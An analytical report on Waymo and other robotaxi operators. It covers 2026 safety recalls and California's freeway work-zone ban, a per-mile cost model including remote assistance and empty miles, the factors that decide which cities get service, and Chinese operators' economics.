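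The ban took effect on November 11, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not announce it until November 17. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to the May 18 incidents. The order will stand until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

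Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it still tests there with a trained person in the car. On November 19 it filed a second freeway recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers says the recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a permanent fix.

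Waymo says the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk was low. If each had a one-in-five chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that none of them did. Construction workers on foot also have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the state had reason to act before anyone got hurt.

Incident counts give only a rough idea of whether the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, when its fleet was larger. But it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and it told NHTSA that there had been "other events." Nobody outside the company knows how many work zones the cars passed correctly in either period. The update may have reduced the rate, but it did not bring it close to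 zero.

The incidents also came in clusters, with 18 of those 24 on four days. Clustering is a risk of giving every car the same software. If one robotaxi misreads a set of cones, the robotaxis behind it are likely to do the same until the company notices, whereas a human driver may well avoid the mistake of the driver ahead.

### School buses, floods and police signals

Waymo's cars have had a similar problem with school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. By December 2025, the school district in Austin had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses illegally, once while a pupil was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five violations came after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software.

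Waymo then recalled 3,067 cars, CarScoops reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on before it had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was in place, Claims Journal reports. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

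Another recall followed in May 2026, after a Waymo car failed to stop for a flooded road. On faster roads, a car that detected water too deep to cross might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo updated its maps and restricted when the cars could drive in bad weather, in effect making their operating domain smaller. NHTSA described these changes as an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

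In November Waymo also recalled its cars because of how they responded to people directing traffic by hand. One car had followed a police officer's signals and then was in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall. The cars had a related difficulty in the San Francisco power cut. They stalled at dark traffic lights, where drivers have to work out among themselves who goes next.

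Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is partly social. A driver who has never seen police cars weave across a freeway to slow traffic will still guess that the police don't want anyone to overtake. No list of traffic rules covers every such improvisation. Hogan expects Waymo to solve these situations one at a time, "recall by recall".

The federal filings suggest that the cars often detected the problem but responded to it wrongly. The cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the school buses, and they had detected the water. In some of the freeway cases, the software gave too much weight to another hazard. Better sensors would do little to prevent such errors, although they might help when the software fails to recognise a construction zone at all.

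### What does a fault that returns show?

Freeway road works are the best-documented case for applying the three tests that distinguish technical from economic obstacles. One test is whether more money would solve the problem without a new invention. Waymo can already buy some of what it needs by paying staff to track planned closures and hiring more remote helpers. It made changes of both kinds in June, but its cars still entered closed lanes.

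Waymo could go further and have a person approve every route past a freeway work zone, but more staff would solve only part of the problem. Remote staff in California already help a stopped car about once every 200 miles, according to figures in Hubbard. A car at a junction can usually wait for an answer, but a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers almost 100 feet every second, so the helper would have to decide well before it reached the cones. That is possible for a closure Waymo knows about in advance but much harder for one that has just appeared.

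Another test is whether companies return when costs fall. Cheaper cars would not bring Waymo back to the freeways, because it already has good commercial reasons to be there. Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, and about 357,000 a week in September, after freeway rides had resumed. Other changes may have contributed to that rise, but Waymo has little reason to give up airport trips if it can make them safely.

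The remaining test is whether a fault returns after a company has paid to fix it. The road-works fault returned within about five months, which points to a technical obstacle. Its return also shows that Waymo's testing did not reveal that the fix was inadequate. Waymo put the software on its whole fleet and resumed freeway driving, presumably because it believed the cars were ready. The testing failure matters beyond road works because Waymo relies on its own tests to decide when any new version is safe to release.

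The autumn incidents may have had a different cause from those in May, so known methods could still solve the problem. Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances" and has not explained them in detail. The repair failed if the cars made the same mistakes as in May, but if they made new ones, it may have worked and left rarer errors behind, as one would expect when driving involves a long tail of rare situations.

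For now, freeway road works look like more of a technical obstacle to unsupervised driving than an economic one. California's ban is also a legal barrier, but the state imposed it because of how Waymo's cars drove and will lift it once the company corrects the fault.

School buses are in some ways a more worrying case, because they are common, the rule is explicit, and a car can stay where it is when its software is uncertain. If the inquiry finds that the update failed, it will be hard to attribute the failure to the rarity of the situation, which occurs every school day. To judge the update, NHTSA will need to know how often the cars waited correctly for a stopped school bus, as well as how often they drove past one.

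## What does a driverless taxi ride cost to provide?

In an ordinary taxi, the driver's time is the biggest expense. In 2019 General Motors put the cost of ride-hailing at about $3 a mile and expected it to fall to about $1 without the driver, according to Axios. Waymo has since removed the driver, but it still charges more than Uber. It has to buy, charge and clean its cars, pay remote staff to help them, and cover the cost of miles driven without passengers. Waymo does not publish these costs, so any estimate has to combine a few public figures with assumed prices.

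### The formula

cost per passenger mile = (running cost per mile + remote staff cost per mile) ÷ share of miles with a passenger + fixed costs ÷ passenger miles

Running costs, which cover electricity, tyres, maintenance and cleaning, rise with every mile. The remote staff cost per mile is the wage bill for remote assistance divided by all the miles the fleet drives. The formula divides both costs per mile by the share of miles driven with a passenger, because empty miles cost money but earn no fare. If half the miles are empty, a running cost of 30 cents a mile becomes 60 cents per passenger mile.

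The operator pays fixed costs whether or not a car moves. They include the car, depots, insurance and staff who answer passengers' calls. The more passenger miles a car drives, the lower these costs are per passenger mile.

Hubbard's figures for California come from state filings. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026 and gave 4.08 million rides averaging 4.25 miles, so they carried passengers for 17.3 million miles, or 52.1 per cent of the total. Waymo had about 2,100 cars in the state, and each averaged roughly 172 miles and 21 rides a day, with passengers aboard for 90 of those miles.

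### Remote assistance is a small part of the bill

Over the same quarter, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. The filings do not show how often the cars needed that help. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked self-driving companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its cars sometimes request advice when they could confidently proceed without it, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

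Waymo refused to tell Markey how many cars it has per remote operator, calling the ratio confidential. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. That works out to an average of about 43 cars per person, so Waymo is mainly keeping secret how the ratio varies by city and hour.

Keeping seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote assistance costs Waymo about 9 cents a mile. The true cost may be lower because about half of the staff work in the Philippines, though the $30 also has to cover supervisors and offices.

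Brooks and Karpathy are right that people still help Waymo's cars, but the saving in labour is large. Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*, based on trip records from human drivers, reports average gross pay of $15.78 a trip and $24.41 a working hour in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 1.5 trips an hour. At that pace, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would have taken human drivers about 260,000 hours, 22 times the hours its remote staff worked.

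Waymo also told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile. In the California filings, assisted stops stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Waymo's claim could still be true, because stops are only some of the requests and two quarters is a short time. If requests per mile stay flat, a fleet five times as large will need about five times as many helpers, and their cost per mile will stay at about 9 cents.

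Waymo seems to have more staff than it needs on an ordinary day. If February's staffing still applied at the summer's rate of stops, staff would have about 36 minutes of paid time for each stop, although Waymo says a typical exchange lasts seconds. Staff spend some of that time handling requests from moving cars and checking whether cars are clean. The rest is a reserve for bad days, which was too small during the San Francisco power cut.

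### Why nearly half the miles are empty

Waymo's cars have always driven many miles empty. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles the cars drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. They had a passenger for 53.6 per cent of those miles. For the rest, they were driving to a pick-up or moving around while waiting for a request.

The passenger share started at 36 per cent and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. As the fleet grew, cars were more often near the next rider, and the average wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes by the end of the period. But miles driven with no ride assigned showed no clear trend.

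The empty share then rose from 41.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 per cent in the third. This alone raised the running cost per passenger mile by about 13 per cent, whatever a mile costs:

Second quarter: 1 ÷ 0.589 = 1.70 miles driven per passenger mile

Third quarter: 1 ÷ 0.521 = 1.92 miles driven per passenger mile

1.92 ÷ 1.70 = 1.13

Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained riders, sent cars to prepare new areas, or positioned cars less efficiently while freeway service was only partly restored. The first two would be costs of growth, which should fall as Waymo gains riders. The third would be a technical failure that raised costs, since Waymo had stopped using freeways because of how its cars drove near road works.

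Electric cars also make empty trips to charge. Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao (2026), in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, estimate that a Jaguar driven continuously in a city would empty its battery in about six hours and need about an hour to recharge to 80 per cent. In practice the cars don't drive continuously. If Waymo recharges them at 20 per cent and stops at 80, a car with a 250-mile range can drive 150 miles between charges, so one that drives 172 miles a day needs a little more than one charge a day.

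Depot location also matters. Waymo's San Francisco service has relied mostly on one depot in the south-east of the city. Afèche and colleagues simulated a robotaxi fleet using New York taxi records, and found that considering each car's battery level when dispatching it raised profit by at least 10.5 per cent over a policy that ignored it. Simple rules captured more than 80 per cent of that gain. Better dispatching can therefore make a fleet more profitable even if the cars drive no better.

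Human drivers have much the same problem. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft cars drive more than 40 per cent of their miles without a passenger. The main difference is that Waymo pays for its own empty miles, while Uber leaves much of the cost to its drivers.

### What the cars cost

Outside estimates put the cost of Waymo's fifth-generation car at about $200,000. Sherwood News estimates $120,000 to $130,000 for the self-driving equipment and about $75,000 for the Jaguar it is fitted to. It estimates that the sixth-generation car, the Ojai, costs roughly $125,000, which is about $75,000 less than the fifth. Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker, builds the Ojai for Waymo, and a similar car sells for about $38,000. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives the same saving per car and reports that the Ojai has 42 per cent fewer sensors.

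The equipment on the Ojai may become much cheaper. Sherwood News uses a Morgan Stanley estimate of $85,000, while Electrek reports a target of less than $20,000. Probably the first figure is the cost in early production and the second is what Waymo hopes to pay when it buys in bulk. If Waymo met the target, the whole car might cost about $58,000.

### Adding it up

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
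| Running cost per mile | $0.30 | Assumption |
| Remote staff cost per mile | $0.09 | Waymo's staffing, at an assumed $30 an hour |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 52.1% | California filings |
| Car, per day | $110 | Estimated price of $200,000, assumed life of five years |
| Depots, depot staff, insurance and passenger support, per car per day | $100 | Assumption |
| Passenger miles per car per day | 90 | California filings, with about 2,100 cars |

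The running cost of 30 cents a mile is higher than older cost models would suggest. The review *How will vehicle automation and electrification affect the automotive maintenance, repair sector?* found that studies of shared electric robotaxis assumed about 6 cents a mile for maintenance and, in one case, 2.6 cents for cleaning. They also assumed that a robotaxi costs no more to maintain than an ordinary car. Thirty cents could also cover electricity and sensor maintenance.

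With these inputs, the cost per passenger mile is:

(0.30 + 0.09) ÷ 0.521 + (110 + 100) ÷ 90 = 0.75 + 2.33 = $3.08

An average ride of 4.25 miles would therefore cost about $13.10. The least certain input is the $100 per car per day for depots and staff. At $30 an hour, that would cover little more than three hours of work and leave nothing for rent or insurance. Every extra $10 a day would add 11 cents per passenger mile.

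Changing one input at a time shows which costs matter most:

| Change | Cost per passenger mile |
|---|---|
| None | $3.08 |
| Empty miles return to 41.1% | $3.00 |
| Remote assistance costs nothing | $2.91 |
| The car costs $125,000 | $2.62 |
| Each car drives 120 passenger miles a day | $2.50 |
| The car costs $58,000 | $2.21 |

On these assumptions, a cheaper car or a busier one would save far more than software that never needed human help. Better software could still cut costs indirectly, for instance by letting cars use freeways and cover more miles with passengers each day.

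The table may understate the cost of empty miles, because its figures are based on a car lasting five years however far it drives. If mileage wears the car out, empty miles use up part of its life, and the summer's rise in empty miles would have added about 23 cents per passenger mile instead of 9.

### How much does a human driver cost?

A ride with a human driver costs about $3.25 a mile, according to a separate Gridwise report. The average fare is $24.62 on Uber and $19.83 on Lyft, and drivers earn $15.78 a trip, or 64 to 80 per cent of the fare. They therefore receive roughly $2.10 to $2.60 per passenger mile, from which they pay for their own cars and fuel.

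By this comparison, a ride in a $200,000 Jaguar costs more than paying a human driver who supplies the car, and a ride in an Ojai costs about the same. The comparison somewhat overstates the robotaxi's relative cost, because its $3.08 includes insurance and passenger support, while drivers' pay does not cover all of what Uber and Lyft spend on these. Gridwise's figures also imply trips of about six to eight miles, which are longer than Waymo's. Human drivers probably cost more per mile on shorter trips, since they spend more of their time on pick-ups.

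Human drivers are cheap partly because some of their time is unpaid. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a study of public transport, estimates that a taxi driver's wage is $1.39 per mile and the car costs $0.82 per mile. If a driver earned that wage on every mile and 40 per cent of miles were driven without a passenger, the cost would be about $3.70 per passenger mile, more than the estimate for the Jaguar.

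California guarantees ride-hail drivers 120 per cent of the local minimum wage plus a per-mile payment, which was 35 cents in 2024. But the guarantee covers only the time between accepting a ride and dropping off the passenger. In *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas*, Jacobs, Reich and colleagues (2024) counted waiting time as well and found that the median passenger driver in California earned $7.12 an hour in January 2022, after expenses and before tips.

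A robotaxi operator cannot pass the cost of an idle car on to a driver. If states required ride-hailing companies to pay drivers for waiting, robotaxis would become more competitive without any change in the technology. Drivers' pay is already rising. Gridwise reports that pay per trip increased 7.6 per cent over the previous year.

### What riders pay

Obi, an app that compares ride prices, has surveyed fares in San Francisco twice. The spring 2025 figures come from CleanTechnica (2025), and the later ones from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

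| Service | Spring 2025 | Reported January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31 per cent to 13 per cent, mostly because Uber raised its prices. Tesla charged $8.17, but its riders waited longer, and Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. Many people will evidently pay extra for a car without a driver, but they may not pay as much when Waymo has five times as many cars to fill.

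Estimates of Waymo's revenue per ride differ, and fares in one city are not enough to determine it. eWeek's *Waymo Eyes $16B Raise at Roughly $110B Valuation* reported revenue of more than $350 million a year in early 2026. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about $17 a ride. Sacra, an investment research company, estimates that revenue was running at $284 million a year at the end of 2025, when Waymo gave 450,000 rides a week, which implies about $12 a ride.

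On a ride that costs $13.10 to provide, Waymo would make almost $4 at a fare of $17 and lose about a dollar at a fare of $12. The public figures are too rough to show whether Waymo loses money on the average ride, but they suggest that any loss is small.

### Where do the losses come from?

A company that loses a dollar on each ride will lose more as it grows, unless its costs fall. Research spending need not rise when Waymo adds cars, and it can be spread over a larger fleet. Expansion costs, such as mapping a city and hiring staff before service starts, should end once the city has enough riders. A company's total loss combines ride losses, research spending and expansion costs, so it is a poor guide to whether the rides are worth selling.

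Other Bets, the division that contains Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Its $372 million of revenue came mainly from robotaxis and internet services, according to Hong. If Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week at $12 to $17 each, it took in about $80 million to $110 million over the quarter, less than a third of the division's revenue.

The division's loss is about $315 for each of those rides. A four-mile taxi ride can't plausibly cost that much to provide. Even if Waymo had charged the full price of 4,000 cars, at $200,000 each, to a single quarter, that would explain only $800 million. Most of the $2.05 billion must therefore have gone on research, expansion and Alphabet's other businesses, though the accounts do not show the split.

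This makes the losses harder to classify as an economic obstacle. Some of the research spending goes to engineers working on problems such as freeway road works. That part of the loss comes from trying to remove a technical obstacle, and cheaper cars would not reduce it.

Growth alone may not cover the spending either. If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars, all of them Ojais costing $125,000, and each gives 21 rides a day at $17, the fleet would earn about $0.9 billion a year after the assumed costs. Other Bets is losing money at a rate of about $8 billion a year. To break even at close to that level of spending, Waymo would need a much larger fleet, busier cars or much cheaper ones. BCG's break-even estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles looks optimistic for a company that also pays for its own research on this scale.

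Waymo's fundraising is less of a market test than it appears, because the company still depended mostly on its parent, Alphabet. Before the $16 billion round closed in February, Fortune (2026) published a Bloomberg report that Alphabet would provide about $13 billion, leaving about $3 billion for outside investors. Their willingness to invest is evidence that the business may eventually be profitable.

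The $5 billion loan in October did come from outside lenders, including PIMCO and Blackstone. When Waymo was still seeking a little over $3 billion, Reuters cited a report that the interest rate could be more than five percentage points above the benchmark. If the final loan carried that margin, it would cost Waymo at least $250 million a year in addition to interest at the benchmark rate. Lenders will finance the expansion, but they apparently consider it risky.

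### The 2020 model and what has changed

Nunes and Hernandez compared the cost of robotaxis with that of owning a car in San Francisco, which is much harder to beat than Uber's price. The Truth About Cars' *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (2020) reports that their model included financing, licensing, insurance, maintenance and energy. They estimated that a robotaxi would cost at least $1.58 a mile, compared with 52 cents for a thrifty owner with a used car.

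The result depended heavily on utilisation, the share of a taxi's capacity that paying passengers use. The journal version, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020), started from 52 per cent. Taxis could match the cost of car ownership only if utilisation reached 100 per cent and profit fell from 27 to 17 cents a mile. No taxi can reach 100 per cent, because it has to drive empty to its next passenger.

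Spreading $1.58 over almost twice as many passenger miles gives about 82 cents per passenger mile, which is still more than 52 cents. The journal article must therefore have compared robotaxis with a more expensive car or used different costs. Either way, the model's robotaxis were far from competing with a cheap used car.

Nunes and Hernandez also considered shared rides, and found that robotaxis could match the cost of car ownership if sharing raised the average number of people aboard from 1.67 to 2.2. Abdelhalim found about 1.4 passengers per Waymo trip in California, and little sign that the number was rising.

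The cost of remote oversight now looks like a less serious concern. It belongs in the calculation, as they insisted, but with 43 cars per helper it is only about 17 cents per passenger mile. Utilisation has barely improved. Waymo's cars had a passenger for 52.1 per cent of their California miles last summer, compared with 52 per cent in the model, although the model may have measured time instead of distance. The assumed cost of $3.08 per passenger mile is nearly twice the model's minimum, and inflation explains only part of the difference.

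Nunes and Hernandez were therefore probably right that robotaxis would struggle to replace private cars, but robotaxis can still compete with taxis. Ride-hailing accounted for only about 1 per cent of miles travelled in 2019, according to Axios, so robotaxis could spread much further if they replaced private cars as well.

A fairer comparison would also count the owner's time, as Nunes and Hernandez recommend. The public transport study puts the cost of owning and running a new car at 82 cents a mile. If a driver averages 25 miles an hour and would pay $15 an hour not to drive, their time adds 60 cents a mile, for a total of $1.42. Waymo's assumed costs are still more than twice that. Cheaper cars would narrow the gap, but running costs and remote assistance alone come to 75 cents per passenger mile as long as almost half the miles are driven empty.

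## Why do driverless vehicles start in some places and not others?

If cost determines where robotaxis go, operators should start where drivers are well paid and riders live close together. If technology determines it, they should start on wide, dry streets. If law determines it, they should start where permits are easy to get. The table roughly rates several places on each factor.

| Place | Well-paid drivers, dense demand | Easy roads and weather | Easy permits | Waymo's position |
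|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | No | Yes | Yes | Open to the public since 2020 |
| San Francisco | Yes | No | No | Open, with its largest fleet |
| Texas and Florida cities | In parts | Mostly | Yes | Open in seven cities |
| Denver | In parts | No | Mostly | Opened to a waiting list in September 2026 |
| Toronto | Yes | No | Unclear | First riders planned for 2028 |
| New York | Yes | No | No | No passenger service in autumn 2026 |
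| London and Tokyo | Yes | No | Partly | No passenger service by September 2026 |

### Phoenix and San Francisco

Phoenix and San Francisco are the most informative pair because their ratings are almost opposite. Phoenix has sunshine and a grid of wide streets. Arizona's government also tried to attract self-driving companies. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016, Uber moved them to Arizona within days. But most people in Phoenix own a car, and the city is so spread out that a taxi may have to drive a long way to its next fare. If cost alone had decided the location, Waymo would have started in Manhattan. Phoenix is therefore evidence against the cost prediction, but because it had both easy roads and easy permits, we can't tell which mattered more.

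San Francisco has steep hills, fog and crowded streets. An operator there needs two state approvals, one from the Department of Motor Vehicles to drive and another from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Waymo chose the city despite these obstacles. Its engineers work nearby, which made testing convenient, but that doesn't explain why Waymo now keeps more cars there than anywhere else.

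Waymo seems to have begun where driving was easy and then put most of its cars where it could sell the most rides. According to Bloomberg figures that Herger reproduces, in September 2026 it had at least 1,200 cars in about 330 square miles around San Francisco, or 3.6 per square mile. It had 7.5 per square mile in Los Angeles but only 1.4 in Phoenix, where its service has been open longest.

### Many cities, few cars

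Seven of the 14 cities in Herger's table are in Texas or Florida: Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Texas barred its cities in 2017 from writing their own rules for automated vehicles, and Florida has allowed cars with no human driver since 2019. Both states also have warm winters, though sudden floods are a hazard for Waymo's cars. Openings in these cities are therefore equally likely whether the main constraint is law or technology.

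Those seven cities have only about a fifth of Waymo's cars. California has three of the 14 cities and more than half of the cars. The number of cities Waymo enters is therefore consistent with a preference for easy rules and mild weather, but the number of cars it sends is more consistent with demand. A small fleet in Houston may also be a cheap way to prepare for a larger one, in which case the seven cities' share of the cars should move closer to their share of the cities as Waymo adds cars.

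Driverless services also need an airport's permission to collect passengers at its terminals. When Waymo opened its San Antonio service to everyone in October, the service included the city's airport. In Dallas, where Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list by August, it was still testing at Love Field airport.

### What a permit changes

California offers something close to an experiment. On August 14, 2026, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to serve the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The Department of Motor Vehicles had approved the same areas the year before (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

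Waymo accepted its first San Diego riders on September 1, only 18 days after the commission's decision. It had announced in July that it would soon take the human supervisors out of its cars there (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). Waymo had evidently done most of the technical work and had the cars in place by August, so the permit was probably the last obstacle. Waiting for it may have delayed the opening by no more than a few weeks.

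Sacramento received the same approval on the same day, but Waymo left it out of its October expansion. That expansion added nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It increased Waymo's total service area by roughly 16 per cent.

Waymo had told reporters that it would enter the newly approved areas gradually, so the law no longer explains Sacramento's wait. The city is flat and rarely gets snow, and its streets are unlikely to be harder to drive than San Francisco's. The better explanation is that a car earns more in a denser city. Among Waymo's American cities, Sacramento most clearly supports the cost prediction, although a wait of a few months is too short to prove much.

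### Snow, New York and other countries

In November 2025 Waymo announced that it would expand to six more cities: Las Vegas, San Diego, Tampa, New Orleans, Detroit and Minneapolis. A year later, it was carrying passengers in the first three. Detroit and Minneapolis have long, snowy winters, so their absence from that group fits the technology prediction. But Waymo had not opened in New Orleans either, where it almost never snows, and Minnesota's law on driverless cars is less settled than Florida's.

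Denver is a better test, because Waymo has opened there despite the snow. It began admitting people from the waiting list on September 1, the same day as in San Diego and Tampa. In October it opened those two cities to everyone, but not Denver. Waymo may have wanted to see how its cars coped with a winter first, or it may have had too few cars. The number of days on which it suspends the Denver service this winter will be better evidence than the opening date, because a company can run robotaxis in a snowy city without cars that can handle snow if it keeps them in the depot whenever it falls.

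Waymo (2026) expects to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. In October 2026 it began mapping the streets with cars driven by people, and it will then test the software with a trained person at the wheel. Tampa took less than ten months from announcement to first riders, whereas Toronto will take at least fourteen. Waymo says it wants to adapt its software to the city's "distinct driving conditions", but it also has to work with a new country's regulators and set up local depots. The longer wait is consistent with technical and legal obstacles but not with weak demand, since Toronto is much denser than Tampa.

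New York is the strongest American evidence that law determines where driverless vehicles start. No other place in the country has so many taxi riders in so small an area. In August 2025 the city let Waymo test up to eight cars in Manhattan and part of Brooklyn, but only with a trained person at the wheel, as state law required. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless services elsewhere in the state, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. New York also has snow, dense crowds and double-parked lorries, so Waymo might not be ready to run without drivers there even if the state allowed it, and nobody can find out while the ban lasts.

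London and Tokyo also have dense demand. Waymo began driving in Tokyo in 2025, with people at the wheel, and announced that year that it would carry passengers in London in 2026. *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company's expansion abroad was still to come on September 1, 2026. In both cities the software has to drive on the left, on older and narrower streets than Phoenix's, and Britain is still putting its 2024 act into effect. It is hard to say which of these is delaying Waymo.

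### Why robotaxis can pay in China

Chinese operators have built robotaxi services comparable in size to Waymo's, even though removing the driver saves less in China because wages are low. If cost is the deciding factor, low wages should make China a poor market, but the operators have succeeded partly because their cars are so cheap. Baidu said in 2024 that its newest Apollo Go car cost about 200,000 yuan, or $28,000. Outside estimates of the cost of Waymo's Jaguar are around seven times as high.

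In a country with low wages, the price of the car can determine whether a robotaxi is worth running. If a taxi driver earns $40 a shift and two drivers share a car each day, removing them saves $80 a day. A $28,000 car that lasts five years costs about $15 a day, which leaves $65 for remote staff, depots and the other costs of running without a driver. A $200,000 car would cost about $110 a day, more than the two drivers it replaced.

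But fares also tend to be low where wages are low. Pony AI, one of Baidu's main rivals, reported in November 2025 that its newest cars in Guangzhou each took in an average of 299 yuan (about $42) a day, which it said covered the cost of running them. Baidu made a similar claim for Wuhan that month, and Pony AI has since made one for Shenzhen.

A claim to break even per vehicle covers only part of the bill. According to 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Pony AI's figures leave out research at head office, the cost of starting in new cities and expansion abroad. The company's operating expenses came to $76.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its fleet at the end of September was 2,768 robotaxis, so those expenses work out at:

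$76.6 million ÷ 2,768 cars ÷ 92 days ≈ $300 per car per day

That is seven times what a Guangzhou car takes in fares. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the money goes on Pony AI's driverless trucks. The expenses also rose by only 3.1 per cent in a year while revenue rose by 75 per cent, so a bigger fleet would lower the expense per car. But even with 20,000 cars, the same spending would come to about $42 per car per day, and each car would have to earn roughly twice what the Guangzhou cars did in 2025.

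Pony AI's unaudited results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), report total revenue of $44.6 million and an operating loss of $68.7 million. About 40 per cent of the revenue came from robotaxis. Robotaxi revenue grew by 165 per cent in a year, and some of that growth came from selling finished cars to partners, who then run them and share the income. *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026), from 每日经济新闻, explains that this lets the fleet grow with less of Pony AI's own money. It also passes the risk of an unprofitable car to the partner. Repeat orders from partners after a year or two of running the cars will be better evidence of profit than Pony AI's own calculation.

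Pony AI's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at 914 million yuan (about $136 million). Most of the increase came from a fall in the value of its investments, so it is a poor measure of how the taxi business is doing.

### What Chinese cities contribute

Chinese operators depend on local governments even more than Waymo depends on American states, because cities issue the permits, often district by district. Pony AI's service in Guangzhou used to cover two separate areas, one in the centre and one in the southern district of Nansha. In April 2026 the company obtained a licence to operate in more of the centre, and it has since joined the two areas into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres (about 390 square miles), which is larger than Waymo's area in Phoenix. Passengers can now take long trips between the districts, which bring in higher fares.

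In 2024 China's national government chose 20 cities and groups of cities for a scheme that installs sensors and communications equipment beside roads, so that cars can receive data about traffic their own sensors cannot detect. Some city governments also control carmakers. Guangzhou's controls GAC and Beijing's controls BAIC, and both companies build robotaxis for Pony AI. A city that grants permits may therefore be creating orders for its own carmaker. Legal and economic obstacles are hard to separate in these cases, because the same authority can remove a legal obstacle and part of the expense.

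The cities also bear some of the consequences when the cars fail. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside, and the police blamed a system malfunction. Many cars were stuck at once, as in San Francisco's power cut. The episode did not end Apollo Go's service, which covered 30 cities by October, according to 虎嗅网.

### Chinese companies abroad

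Fares affect where companies launch, along with permits and local support. Chinese operators have permits and support at home, but Pony AI is also expanding abroad and says it is focusing on markets with higher fares. It began carrying passengers in Zagreb, the Croatian capital, in April 2026, and in September it started driverless trial rides there for invited guests. It is also testing in Manchester and preparing for London. Its plans for foreign markets include more than 4,000 robotaxis, but it is still negotiating the agreements for them.

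WeRide, another Chinese operator, had more than 1,800 vehicles by the end of July 2026 and was active in over 60 cities in 13 countries. In the third quarter, 45.7 per cent of its 322 million yuan in revenue came from abroad, where its margins are higher, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). The company still loses money, and not all of this revenue comes from taxis, because it also sells driver-assistance systems.

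These moves fit the cost prediction well. The companies developed their driving systems in cities that welcomed them, and are now taking their cheap cars to places where a ride sells for several times as much. Zagreb is not Europe's richest taxi market, which suggests that Pony AI also looked for a city that would let it start early.

### Why trucks look like a better business

Long-distance trucking seems to suit automation better than taxis do. A truck can spend almost its whole trip on a freeway, and its operator can master one route at a time instead of every street in a city. Paxton (2026) explains in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that driving these trucks is hard work and that companies struggle to hire drivers despite good wages.

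United States law also limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before they must take 10 hours off. Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or roughly 18 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour. A driver working alone would need about 28 hours, including the 10-hour break. A driverless truck could arrive 10 hours earlier and start on its next load.

Aurora runs the best-known American driverless trucking service. It wants to charge more than $2 a mile when it provides the truck and insurance, and more than 85 cents a mile when a haulage company buys the truck and pays Aurora only for the automated driver, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). A human driver costs an American haulage company about $1 a mile in wages and benefits, so an automated driver at 85 cents would save it only about 15 cents a mile.

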